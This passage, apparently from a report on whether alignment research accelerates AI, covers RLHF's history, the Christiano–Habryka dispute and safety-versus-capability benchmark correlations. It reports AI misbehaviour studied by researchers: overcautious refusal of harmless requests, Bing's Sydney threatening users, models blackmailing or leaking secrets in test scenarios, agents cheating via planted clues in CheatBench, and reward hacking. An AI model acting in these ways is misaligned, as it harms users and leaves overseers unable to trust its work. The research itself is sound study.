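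Publication probably mattered more for Chinchilla. Several well-funded developers had trained badly unbalanced models by then, including Google, whose parent company also owned DeepMind. But finding the mistake took little compute. In one of DeepMind's three methods, the largest test runs each used about half a percent of Gopher's compute. Kaplan and colleagues had also pointed out that two of their formulas contradicted each other at large scales, by their rough estimate at about one and a half times Gopher's compute. Someone would probably have investigated the contradiction before long, especially as training runs became more expensive.

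The 2020 team could also have published less. Forecasts and legal thresholds need only the curve relating loss to compute, while the advice on parameters and tokens is mainly useful to people training models. But leaving out the advice would have protected very little, since it was wrong. The curve was the part that could persuade a company to pay for a larger model, and forecasters needed it too.

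## Did RLHF speed up AI?

RLHF is the alignment technique that critics most often blame for speeding up AI. Alignment researchers developed it, OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, and ChatGPT brought a huge number of users and a lot of investment to AI. People disagree about how much of this would have happened without RLHF, or if someone else had developed a version of it a little later.

### Learning from comparisons

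Reinforcement learning trains a system to collect as much reward as possible, so somebody has to define the reward. In a video game, the reward can be the score. But nobody has a formula for a good backflip or a helpful answer, and a person can't rate every attempt, because a system may need thousands of hours of practice.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, dealt with this by training a reward model to predict which behaviour people would prefer. Contractors read a short description of a task, watched pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip in each pair. The reward model gave every clip a score *r*, and the researchers assumed that a person would prefer clip 1 to clip 2 with probability

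$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}$$

Two clips with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a clip that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Training adjusted the reward model's scores until they predicted the contractors' choices as well as possible. Meanwhile, the main system practised to raise its score, and the contractors compared clips of its latest behaviour, which helped stop it from exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

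The contractors gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did. Between 15 minutes and five hours of a person's time was enough for most of the Atari games and simulated robot tasks the team tried. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

Other researchers had already trained systems on human ratings, but only on much simpler tasks. Christiano had considered using feedback generated by a program, until Dario Amodei, then his manager at OpenAI, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing. An early attempt with language models in 2017 didn't look promising enough to scale up. By 2019 a team under Geoffrey Irving had RLHF working on language models.

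### InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3 in three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This is supervised training, and it used about 13,000 prompts.
2. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers that models had written. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned to predict their preferences. Ranking nine answers gives 36 comparisons, so this was an efficient use of their time.
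3. The model from step 1 wrote answers to 31,000 prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted its weights to increase

$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{0}(y \mid x)}$$

Here *r* is the reward model's score for answer *y* to prompt *x*. The fraction compares how likely the model is to give that answer now with how likely it was before step 3. β sets the size of the penalty for drifting from the model as it was before that step. Without the penalty, the model would be freer to find answers that the reward model overrates.

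Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3 got a carefully chosen prompt with examples. The RLHF training took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 that GPT-3 had needed. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF improved helpfulness more than making a model a hundred times larger. They wrote that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was currently more cost-effective than training larger models. They meant this as good news for alignment, but it also gave companies a commercial reason to use RLHF.

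### New ability, or better use of the old?

The small model had not acquired the large one's skills. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested GPT-3 and InstructGPT models on removing offensive words from a sentence, a task with a checkable answer. InstructGPT with about 1.3 billion parameters succeeded 2.5% of the time, compared with 35.6% for the largest InstructGPT and 38.5% for the largest GPT-3. OpenAI's public InstructGPT models may not all have gone through the reinforcement learning step, so this is only a rough test of the whole training method. OpenAI later reported that GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on multiple-choice exam questions before RLHF and 74.0% after.

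InstructGPT's scores at first fell on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, a drop that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". They recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training. They also found that GPT-3 could already do many of the tasks on which InstructGPT looked better, such as answering questions about code, but needed more careful prompting.

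RLHF mostly brought out abilities that the model already had. This could still count as capabilities spillover, because an ability that takes an expert an hour of prompting to bring out is worth little to most customers. Some of the gains were also hard to distinguish from gains in competence. On tasks that required sticking to a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

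The training increased the model's obedience more than its safety. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. The advantage disappeared without that instruction, and InstructGPT wrote much more toxic text than GPT-3 when asked for it.

### The dispute of 2023

Early in 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release, Christiano published a defence of his work on RLHF. He thought the simplest plausible ways to align AI all train a model on people's judgements of what it does. He expected RLHF, the basic version, to have problems once people could no longer tell good actions from bad ones. Researchers had proposed remedies, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, or giving the judge AI assistants. But these also depend on learning from expensive human feedback, which most machine learning researchers before 2017 considered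 impractical. Christiano built the basic version so that people would start working on the harder ones.

Christiano guessed, "wildly" in his own word, that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and that powerful AI would arrive a few days sooner as a result. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

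Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thought this was far too low. ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation, and he estimated that ChatGPT's effect was equivalent to $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He attributed most of that effect to RLHF, since it seemed to be the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

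Christiano at first called the $10 billion figure unreasonable. He objected that if every important event got this much credit (the transformer, GPT-3, the founding of OpenAI, Google's early caution), the total would be many times the actual investment. But Habryka had in mind total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, including spending inside large companies. The $10 billion is 2–5% of that, which Christiano was happy to accept.

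They still had to convert the extra spending into time. If progress were proportional to spending, an extra 2–5% for one year would advance AI by between one and two and a half weeks. Christiano's estimate was lower because he expected diminishing returns. Habryka's was higher, partly because Habryka thought the money drawn in by ChatGPT would go more directly towards general AI than most AI spending does, which might make each dollar three to five times as harmful.

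| Who | What the estimate covers | Powerful AI comes sooner by |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and language models, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | 2–5% more AI investment | 1–2 weeks (under 1 week if only for one year) |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT, all things considered | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | ChatGPT's effect on investment and competition | 8–16 weeks |

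Much of the apparent gap comes from comparing the first row with the last, which are estimates of different things. The estimates of the effect of ChatGPT's release alone differ by a factor of about four to eight. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would make RLHF's share at least four to eight weeks.

All of these figures are guesses, and the investment total is especially doubtful. A commenter calculated that if four big technology companies each put $50 billion into AI in a year, each would have to hire about 55,000 people, when their whole workforces numbered 100,000 to 200,000. The commenter instead guessed $50 billion for all the major companies together, which would make $10 billion 20% of the total. Habryka also raised the estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half in February, after analysts at the bank UBS reported that it had reached 100 million monthly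 users faster than any other consumer app they could recall.

### Would imitation have been enough?

Christiano thought supervised training on good conversations would have produced a similar ChatGPT, which would mean RLHF deserves little of the credit. He pointed to two OpenAI models from 2022. Text-davinci-002 was trained to imitate good answers, and text-davinci-003 was trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model. In the comparisons he had seen, the second was only modestly better. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy for anyone to use and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become.

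The InstructGPT experiments are less favourable to Christiano's view. In 73% of comparisons, raters preferred the full 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to a version trained only to imitate demonstrations. But text-davinci-002 was a stronger baseline than that version, because it was also trained to imitate the model outputs that reviewers rated highest. Some people would call this RLHF too, since it uses human ratings to decide what the model should learn, and on that broader definition Christiano's alternative to RLHF was partly a form of RLHF. The comparison between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 isn't clean either, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying data or training in other ways.

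Average preferences may also miss how badly a model behaves when users provoke it, which is what matters most to a company. In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine that sometimes called itself Sydney and insulted or threatened users. The writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka took this as strong evidence that the next best method didn't produce a viable product. Another participant thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, and that supervised training on highly rated examples could have done much better. Unlike Sydney, text-davinci-002 and Google's early LaMDA didn't get stuck repeating themselves, even though neither had used RLHF.

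Two later facts help a little. Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been running on GPT-4, so a weak underlying model wasn't the problem. Microsoft first responded by capping conversations at five turns. This was the sort of crude fix Christiano expected companies to find, although it made the product less useful.

Researchers have since found ways to train models on people's preferences without the reinforcement learning used in 2022. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes several methods, including direct preference optimisation (DPO), which also drops the separate reward model. DPO trains the model directly on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the starting model. Another method, KTO, only requires each answer to be labelled good or bad. Christiano was right that developers could replace the reinforcement learning, but these methods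 still depend on people judging a model's outputs, which was the central idea of RLHF.

### Would somebody else have built it?

Christiano was sure that RLHF would arrive eventually. In Dwarkesh Patel's 2023 interview *Paul Christiano*, he called his contribution "mostly a case of acceleration". He thought John Schulman, whose team at OpenAI built ChatGPT, would have developed RLHF or something equally good. Habryka didn't accept Schulman as evidence, because Schulman was also motivated by safety and might not have worked on RLHF if people had warned that it would remove an obstacle to selling AI. Habryka wanted evidence from teams with no connection to Christiano.

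Before ChatGPT, hardly anyone had invested in making RLHF work on large models except OpenAI and labs that its former staff had founded or joined. Habryka says that no capabilities-focused lab set up its own RLHF system in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The gap was actually almost two and a half years. Anthropic had an RLHF system, but its founders came from OpenAI. DeepMind used RLHF for Sparrow, a chatbot it described in September 2022, but one of the project's leaders, Geoffrey Irving, had also come from OpenAI. The idea itself was widely available. Ouyang and colleagues list earlier work by many other groups that used human feedback as a reward in translation, dialogue and story writing.

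If others would soon have done the same RLHF research, doing it first did less harm and less good. One critic concluded that the research must in that case have been roughly neutral. Christiano replied that the main effect anyone has in science is to make things happen sooner, and that his team started before RLHF mattered commercially, so alignment researchers could move on to harder problems earlier.

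Christiano himself says the weak point of this defence is that those harder problems had to wait anyway. He had expected debate and similar methods to start giving interesting results on models like Curie, a version of GPT-3 with about 7 billion parameters, but he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. The offensive-words experiment ran into the same difficulty, since models of about a billion parameters could barely use written feedback. He said the most compelling argument against the work's impact was that alignment researchers could have left RLHF to others and spent the time on methods that worked at smaller scales.

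### Does delay only store up a faster jump?

If OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, Christiano expected that GPT-4, which came out three and a half months later, or its successor would probably have caused a similar shock. Until then, the gap between what AI could do and what people believed it could do would have kept growing. Investors would have arrived later, but there would have been more easy improvements left to make. He told Patel that if AI development slowed by a year, faster progress later would cancel perhaps half to two thirds of the delay. By that estimate, a two-week delay in 2022 would have shrunk to five to seven days.

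The timing of the lost weeks also matters. If RLHF brought both public awareness of AI and powerful AI forward by a week, the period between them would stay the same length, and the lost week would come from the earlier years, when few people were preparing. Christiano considered this a small loss. But Habryka worried that ChatGPT had also changed the later period by turning Google and Microsoft into eager competitors, which would speed up progress and make regulation harder. Another commenter thought large companies might welcome regulation that kept smaller rivals out.

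Christiano didn't think this made acceleration harmless. In the interview he said the publicity around ChatGPT was probably bad on balance, though much less bad than speeding up AI in general. He also argued that alignment research could never do net harm if the only reason to slow AI were to leave more time for alignment. That claim is too strong, because the research could still bring dangerous AI closer by more than it brings alignment closer.

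He sees the present as far more urgent. In Patel's second interview, *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down, and argues that they should pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and secrets from theft. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) explains that automated AI research could speed up further AI research, so that progress accelerates very quickly. In 2023, he already thought that a pause becomes more valuable as more people use the time to prepare.

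### From raters to checkers and critics

People debating this in 2023 were mostly thinking about revenue. Christiano defended RLHF partly by claiming that it didn't seem to increase the capabilities most relevant to risk, and affected them only by making AI more useful. Developers' later work makes that claim harder to defend.

From 2024 on, developers got large gains by applying reinforcement learning to problems with checkable answers. The procedure resembles step 3 of InstructGPT, but it replaces the reward model with a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs code. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this kind of training raised a model's score on a difficult maths competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek used a simplified version of PPO and kept the penalty for drifting from the starting model. It avoided learned reward models for this stage because the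 model being trained might exploit their mistakes.

RLHF gave developers a few years of practice in running reinforcement learning on large language models, along with some of the software. Christiano recalls that the team had to build a lot of infrastructure for it in 2018 and 2019. But PPO came from ordinary research on games and robots, and using a program to check answers is an obvious idea that needs no human feedback. RLHF probably led developers to start training models on program-checked answers sooner, perhaps by months, but nobody has measured this. Any such gain would matter more than ChatGPT's popularity, because skill at mathematics and programming helps AI systems do AI research.

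Methods for overseeing AI have also become a source of training data. Human raters miss mistakes, especially in long pieces of code, so OpenAI trained models called critics to help them by commenting on another model's work. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues reported that people preferred the critics' comments to human ones in 63% of cases involving naturally occurring errors in code. The critics also found hundreds of mistakes in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked as flawless. Correcting those mistakes would give OpenAI better training data as well as better oversight. The critics sometimes invented problems, though teams of people and critics did so less often than critics alone.

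Other methods do much of the process without human raters. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, introduced in December 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, and developers train on the rewritten versions. Anthropic aimed to make models harmless with far less human labelling, but a developer could just as well write principles about clear explanations or efficient code. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* used a similar loop with human criticism. A model wrote several revisions of an answer, and the researchers picked the one that best followed the feedback and trained on the chosen revisions.

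An alignment researcher recommended doing research on more efficient RLHF privately, because it might boost capabilities, but was happy to encourage work on AI-assisted oversight and on adversarial training, which searches for inputs that make a model fail. A reader asked why those two were safer. The reader pointed out that Google seemed to be holding back its language models because they sometimes produced offensive text, and adversarial training might fix that.

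According to the summary of the 2026 interview, Christiano expects work of this kind, including better graders and fixes for reward hacking (getting a high reward without doing what the developer wanted), to help with alignment for the next few generations of models. The same improvements make reinforcement learning more productive, since a model that can't cheat its grader has to learn the task to earn a high reward. He also thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The harder methods that RLHF was meant to prepare for have therefore become useful to developers before anyone knows whether they will be good enough for safety.

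### Engineering without a theory

RLHF draws on almost no theory of how networks learn or represent the world. Christiano argued in a 2016 essay, which Morgan S (2026) revisits in *Prosaic AI alignment*, that developers might build general AI without any "fundamentally new ideas about the nature of intelligence", and that alignment researchers should prioritize this scenario. RLHF fits that priority. Ouyang and colleagues call their model "a big black box" and say they can't infer its beliefs, so they measured whether its statements were true instead of whether it was honest.

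This weakens the link between spillover and the science-of-cognition framing. RLHF would count as alignment research even under a much narrower definition that included only attempts to make models do what people intend. It spilled over because customers want models that do what they ask. Christiano made much the same point to Patel, saying that some degree of alignment makes AI much more usable, so getting a system to do what people want is part of the technology, alongside its capabilities.

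He didn't conclude that people should stop working on alignment to slow AI down. He compared stopping to opposing improvements to the tax system so that taxes stay painful and voters resist new ones. He told Patel that someone who wants slower progress should start with other parts of the technology, such as computing power.

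## Can the two kinds of progress be told apart by measurement?

RLHF made models both more obedient and more useful, and people still disagree about whether to call it alignment or capabilities research. Some safety researchers would settle such questions by measurement rather than argument, comparing a piece of work's effect on safety with its effect on capability.

### Reporting two numbers

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) compare three hypothetical models in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. A researcher starts with Model A. Model B scores better than A on some safety metric but is otherwise no more capable. Model C scores better on the safety metric and is also more capable in general. B is clearly an improvement, but C may not be. A more intelligent system avoids more mistakes, but it can also do more damage, either by itself or when someone malicious uses it.

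They therefore ask researchers to report how much any new method improves a safety metric and how much it improves general capability, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks. A method improves the balance between safety and capability if it makes models safer than they would have become by default. More cautious researchers can look for methods that hardly affect capability.

Hendrycks and Mazeika's running example is anomaly detection, which means detecting inputs unlike anything in the training data. A network that sorts photographs of animals should flag a photograph of a lorry instead of classifying it as an animal. Among standard image networks, the more accurate ones are also better at this. A researcher could therefore improve the detection score just by building a more accurate network, but Hendrycks and Mazeika don't count that as a contribution to safety, since ordinary progress would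 have brought it anyway. Other methods improve detection without much change in accuracy, and they count those as contributions to safety.

They divide truthfulness in a similar way. A model may give more true answers because it knows more, because it is better at judging how sure to be, or because it is more honest. Knowing more is a capability, so they advise safety researchers to work on the other two. They are more critical of training on users' preferences, as in RLHF, because users prefer smarter assistants.

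Hendrycks's organisation, the Center for AI Safety, has adopted a rule along these lines. According to its *AI Safety Research* page, it does not pursue research that makes models safer by improving their general capabilities. The rule still allows work that might help capabilities researchers in other ways. The centre has also published capability tests, which don't make models stronger themselves but give developers a target, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

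One objection is that safety researchers have to help build capable models because some safety problems only appear in them. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that many others are already advancing capabilities, and safety researchers can study the resulting models when they arrive. That seems right for most safety teams, though it is less reassuring if dangerous models arrive soon after the first useful ones.

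### From a table of scores to a correlation

All of this depends on having a good safety metric. If a score rises whenever models become more capable, a company can train a larger model and advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, use their title's word for this practice and devised a way to find the tests that allow it:

1. Collect the scores of many models on many capability benchmarks (standard tests). Put them in a table *B* with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescale every column to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
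2. Find the weighted sum of the columns that spreads the models out most. The list of weights is the first principal component, PC₁, and each model's weighted sum, *B* · PC₁, is its capability score.
3. Rank the models by capability score, then rank them again by a safety benchmark, with higher scores meaning safer. Calculate how well the two rankings agree.

The measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation. With no ties, it is

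$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 100%, opposite rankings give −100%, and unrelated ones give something near zero.

Five invented models illustrate the procedure. Because there are only two capability tests and their scores tend to rise together, the first principal component weights them equally. Model E is 1.41 standard deviations above the mean on both, so its capability score is (1.41 + 1.41)/√2, or 2.0.

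| Model | Maths | Reading | Capability score (rank) | Truthfulness (rank) | Resisting flattery (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 50 | −1.0 (4) | 42 (4) | 70 (2) |
| B | 40 | 40 | −1.5 (5) | 38 (5) | 62 (4) |
| C | 50 | 45 | −0.5 (3) | 51 (3) | 75 (1) |
| D | 60 | 55 | 1.0 (2) | 64 (1) | 66 (3) |
| E | 70 | 60 | 2.0 (1) | 60 (2) | 58 (5) |

On truthfulness, only D and E change places. The squared rank differences add up to 2, which gives a correlation of 1 − 12/120, or 90%. On resisting flattery, they add up to 26, which gives −30%. A developer could probably improve the truthfulness score just by building a stronger model, but would need a different approach to improve the flattery score. With only five models, though, a figure like −30% could easily be due to chance.

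### Results for chat models

Ren and colleagues applied this to 26 chat models and 12 capability benchmarks. The first principal component captured about 71% of the variation in the capability scores, so a single number summarises these models' scores fairly well. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. For comparison, students' maths scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%, and Ren and colleagues call anything below 40% low.

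| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising what is morally acceptable | 82.2 |
| ANLI | Drawing correct inferences from text chosen to fool models | 81.5 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding popular misconceptions | 81.2 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7 |
| GPQA | Answering very hard science questions | 77.7 |
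| RMS calibration error on MMLU | Being as confident as one is accurate | 20.1 |
| Three kinds of jailbreak | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −28.4 to −42.8 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −81.1 to −87.5 |

Scores on the first five tests correlate with capability about as strongly as SAT scores correlate with ACT scores. Chinchilla did much better than Gopher on TruthfulQA, a test of misconceptions, although DeepMind had only set out to make better use of its compute. Hendrycks's own benchmark, ETHICS, came out badly, which counts in the method's favor.

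Ren and colleagues suggest that models' scores on tests of knowledge tend to correlate with their capability, but their scores on tests of behaviour tend not to. For example, a model needs to understand morality to do well on ETHICS, while MACHIAVELLI measures how it acts when a game rewards bad conduct.

The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of topic. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. RMS calibration error measures the mismatch between confidence and accuracy directly. The Brier score, another common measure, mixes it with accuracy. In the simplest case, where a model always has confidence *c* and is right a fraction *p* of the time,

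$$\text{Brier score} = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

and lower is better. A model that is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.21. A model that is always 95% confident and right 90% of the time is overconfident, but its Brier score is 0.09. Across chat models, the Brier score's correlation with accuracy was 95.5%, against 20.1% for RMS calibration error. A developer who reported Brier scores could present a smarter model as one that knows its limits.

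GPQA's correlation with general capability means less than it seems to. Researchers built GPQA to study scalable oversight, in which people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. A model's own score on hard science questions was always going to measure capability. The correlation doesn't show whether a non-expert can reach the right answer with help from an untrusted model, which is what matters for oversight. Ren and colleagues complain that oversight researchers often settle for better answers to the questions. That may be fair, but it needs evidence about the research itself.

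Large negative correlations are also hard to interpret. WMDP's −87.5% on biology means that it tracks capability even more closely than ETHICS does, but in the opposite direction. Ren and colleagues still consider it safe from misuse in advertising, because developers can't improve the score by building a generally stronger model. But WMDP measures a dangerous part of capability rather than a separate property, and developers then try to remove that part while keeping the rest.

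### Do the results hold for newer models?

The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier and are weak by today's standards. Newer studies measure capability in other ways, so none is an exact replication.

The finding about tests of knowledge has held up well. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 benchmarks that ranked models reliably. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with each other, though more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. The overall pattern was similar for models released before and after October 2024.

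In one question from BBQ, one of the bias tests, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlates more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is also often the only bias result that companies publish when they release a model.

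Refusal tests, by contrast, clearly measure something other than general capability, and models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often. But Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks rank models similarly partly because of how researchers score them. Whether another AI model scored the tests predicted similar rankings better than whether the tests covered the same subject. Some of the correlation between a safety test and a capability test may therefore come from how they are scored.

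Results for behaviour are much less stable. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured capability as the average of MMLU and GPQA scores, and put models in fictional situations where they could blackmail someone or leak secrets. The correlation between capability and good behaviour was −44% among 21 models from 2024 and 2025, but −16% when they expanded the set to 40. For resistance to jailbreaks, the correlation went from 8% to 34%. Neither change is statistically clear, so these figures are a reason not to rely on the older correlations, but they don't show that the relationship has shifted with newer models.

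Small samples can be badly misleading here. Wang and colleagues saw what looked like a tradeoff between two safety tests, with a correlation of −64% across seven models, but the correlation was 2% across 18 models.

The overall figure also depends on which companies' models are in the sample. Among Anthropic's five models, the more capable ones behaved better in the blackmail and leaking scenarios, with a correlation of 71%. Among Mistral's four, the correlation was −100%, so each more capable model behaved worse than the last. OpenAI's o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaking 99% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3, with a similar capability score, did so 19% of the time. Four or five models per company are too few to prove much, but *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found a similar split. Larger Gemma models from Google resisted attacks better than smaller ones, while larger Llama and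 Qwen models resisted them less well. Capability doesn't seem to determine how a model behaves. The developer's choices make a large difference, which is encouraging for efforts to improve safety separately from capability.

*PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 10% between safe behaviour and general capability. It measures capability by models' ratings on LMArena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. Ren and colleagues had used the same kind of rating, under the site's earlier name, to measure alignment, and found a 62.1% correlation with capability. The use of these ratings to measure both properties fits Ren and colleagues' conclusion about preference tests, but it also shows that researchers have to decide what a test measures before calculating any correlation.

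A more difficult problem is that bad behaviour often takes skill. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, gave AI agents hard assignments along with planted opportunities to cheat, such as a log file revealing where a colleague had saved some answers. Overall cheating rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. Two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, cheated less than several current ones, partly because they found fewer of the clues. In symbols,

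$$P(\text{cheats}) = P(\text{finds the clue}) \times P(\text{cheats after finding it})$$

If a weak agent finds 40% of the clues and a strong one finds 90%, and both use half of what they find, they will cheat 20% and 45% of the time. The strong agent looks more than twice as dishonest, even though both are equally likely to cheat once they find a clue. Phan and colleagues counted clues found as well as clues used, and saw that the older models were also less likely to cheat after finding one. Skill therefore explains only part of the difference, which a single cheating score correlated with capability couldn't have shown.

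A model can seem honest on a test merely because it knows the answers. A 2025 benchmark called MASK measures what a model believes separately from what it says under pressure. The Center for AI Safety reports that larger models held more accurate beliefs but were no more honest. Better measurement can therefore separate properties that older tests mixed together.

### What a correlation leaves out

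The two ways of measuring can lead to different conclusions about the same research. Hendrycks and Mazeika compare one model before and after a change, while Ren and colleagues look at correlations across many models. If human preference is the safety metric, RLHF does well by the first method, because it made people like a model's answers much more and barely changed its exam scores. By the second method, human preference is mostly a measure of capability, so RLHF looks much less like safety progress. Critics chiefly blame RLHF for the money and competition that followed ChatGPT, which neither method captures because benchmarks can only measure changes in a model.

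Correlations across models can also hide successful safety work. Suppose the companies with the most computing power also have the largest safety teams. Their models will be both the strongest and the safest, so capability and safety will be highly correlated, even if the models would be dangerous without those teams. Ren and colleagues acknowledge a similar case, saying that if developers widely adopt a technique that makes robustness rise with capability, researchers can move on to other problems. But a high correlation might then result from good safety research, and it would be a mistake to cut that research because of the correlation.

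A safety property can matter a great deal even if it improves as models become more capable. For example, more capable models probably recommend fewer dangerous drug doses, which is important to patients. Ren and colleagues don't deny this, but they advise safety researchers to work on the problems that stronger models won't fix anyway.

That advice is good only if the fix comes early enough, and a rank correlation doesn't measure how fast a score improves. In the invented example, truthfulness scores run from 38 to 64. If they ran from 38.0 to 38.4 in the same order, the correlation would still be 90%, but nobody could expect a stronger model to solve the problem. This is why Ren and colleagues also look at the slope. A safety team would also need to know how much truthfulness is enough, and how capable models will be by the time they reach it.

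Test scores also don't measure how much sooner alignment or danger will arrive, and whether spillover does net harm depends on that timing. Goodfire's hallucination experiment looks excellent on the two-number test, but the method could still speed up danger at least as much as alignment, especially if other developers use it to train models for tasks unrelated to honesty.

### Findings that come without a safety score

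Hendrycks and Mazeika's proposal works best for methods that are applied to a model. Much of the research that the science-of-cognition framing counts as alignment doesn't produce such a method. When Anthropic's researchers described induction heads, they didn't change any model's safety or capability, so they would have reported zero for both. The same is true of the first scaling laws.

Ren and colleagues left transparency research out of their study because it had no well-established benchmarks. They also left out anomaly detection and trojans (hidden behaviours that a secret trigger sets off). Researchers can at least count how many anomalies or triggers a method catches, but it is much harder to score how well a method helps them understand a model. A tool might score well on explaining what single neurons do and still not help predict what the whole model will do.

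The best reply is that relying on argument instead of measurement is worse. Ren and colleagues set out arguments for and against most of the research areas they cover, under headings that call the arguments "dubious", and then check the data. One argument holds that robustness to attack is separate from intelligence, just as a person who can tolerate poison is no cleverer for it. Another holds that a robust model must have better internal representations, and that better generalisation is the essence of intelligence. Both sound reasonable, but a researcher could not have used either to choose between tests of robustness. ANLI and human-written jailbreaks both test robustness, yet the measured correlation with general capabilities was 81.5% for ANLI and about −30% for the jailbreaks.

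They also warn readers not to rely on their own suggested distinction between knowledge and behaviour without testing it. Dan H similarly argued in 2023 that measurement could separate alignment from capabilities, though he conceded that nobody could do so by analysing concepts.

This is a strong argument against sorting research by definition alone, whether by its content or its aim, and a persuasive case for measuring wherever there is something to measure. Intuition is unreliable, but basic science still lacks the measurements that would replace it, and researchers also need judgement to decide which tests count as safety tests and how low a correlation has to be.

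Researchers can partly tell the two kinds of progress apart by waiting until someone turns a finding into a tool, then measuring the tool. Subtracting test awareness from Claude Sonnet 4.5 was an intervention on a model, so its effects on both safety and capability could be reported, as could the effect of H3's design on perplexity. These measurements would eventually give a rough record of what a line of basic research had led to, if people could agree on how much of each tool to credit to the original finding. But they come too late to guide the decision to publish that finding. H3's results, for example, appeared a year after induction heads became public.

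## Does the broad framing leave any line between alignment and capabilities research?

Someone choosing a project or awarding a grant has to classify research before anyone has turned its findings into a tool and measured that tool. People have suggested classifying it by its likely effects, the researcher's aim, whether it helps AI do what users intend, or the kind of question it addresses.

### Sorting research by its effects

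The simplest rule is to count work as alignment research if it helps make AI more aligned, and as capabilities research if it helps make AI more capable. Ngo gives three objections to this rule in *Defining alignment research*.

The effects of good research are very hard to predict, because great discoveries often connect subjects that had looked separate. Physicists who studied the motions of the stars ended up with laws for every object on Earth, and Darwin's work on barnacles and finches led to principles that govern all life. Ngo expects big breakthroughs in understanding neural networks to be useful in many ways too. His examples include RLHF, AI critics, and eliciting latent knowledge, a line of research that tries to get a model to report knowledge its outputs leave out. This would help with safety if that knowledge included the fact that the model's own plan was dangerous. The same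 techniques might also bring out what AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, has learned about how proteins fold.

Ngo also objects that alignment researchers disagree about which effects are good. Yudkowsky thinks alignment is so difficult that most existing research is useless or actively harmful, while Christiano has defended work on both RLHF and language model agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. The two could agree on all of a paper's effects and still classify it differently. A rule based on net effect would also classify the same paper differently depending on when someone expects dangerous AI, because in the toy model from earlier in this report, the same finding can help if dangerous AI is near and do harm if it is far off.

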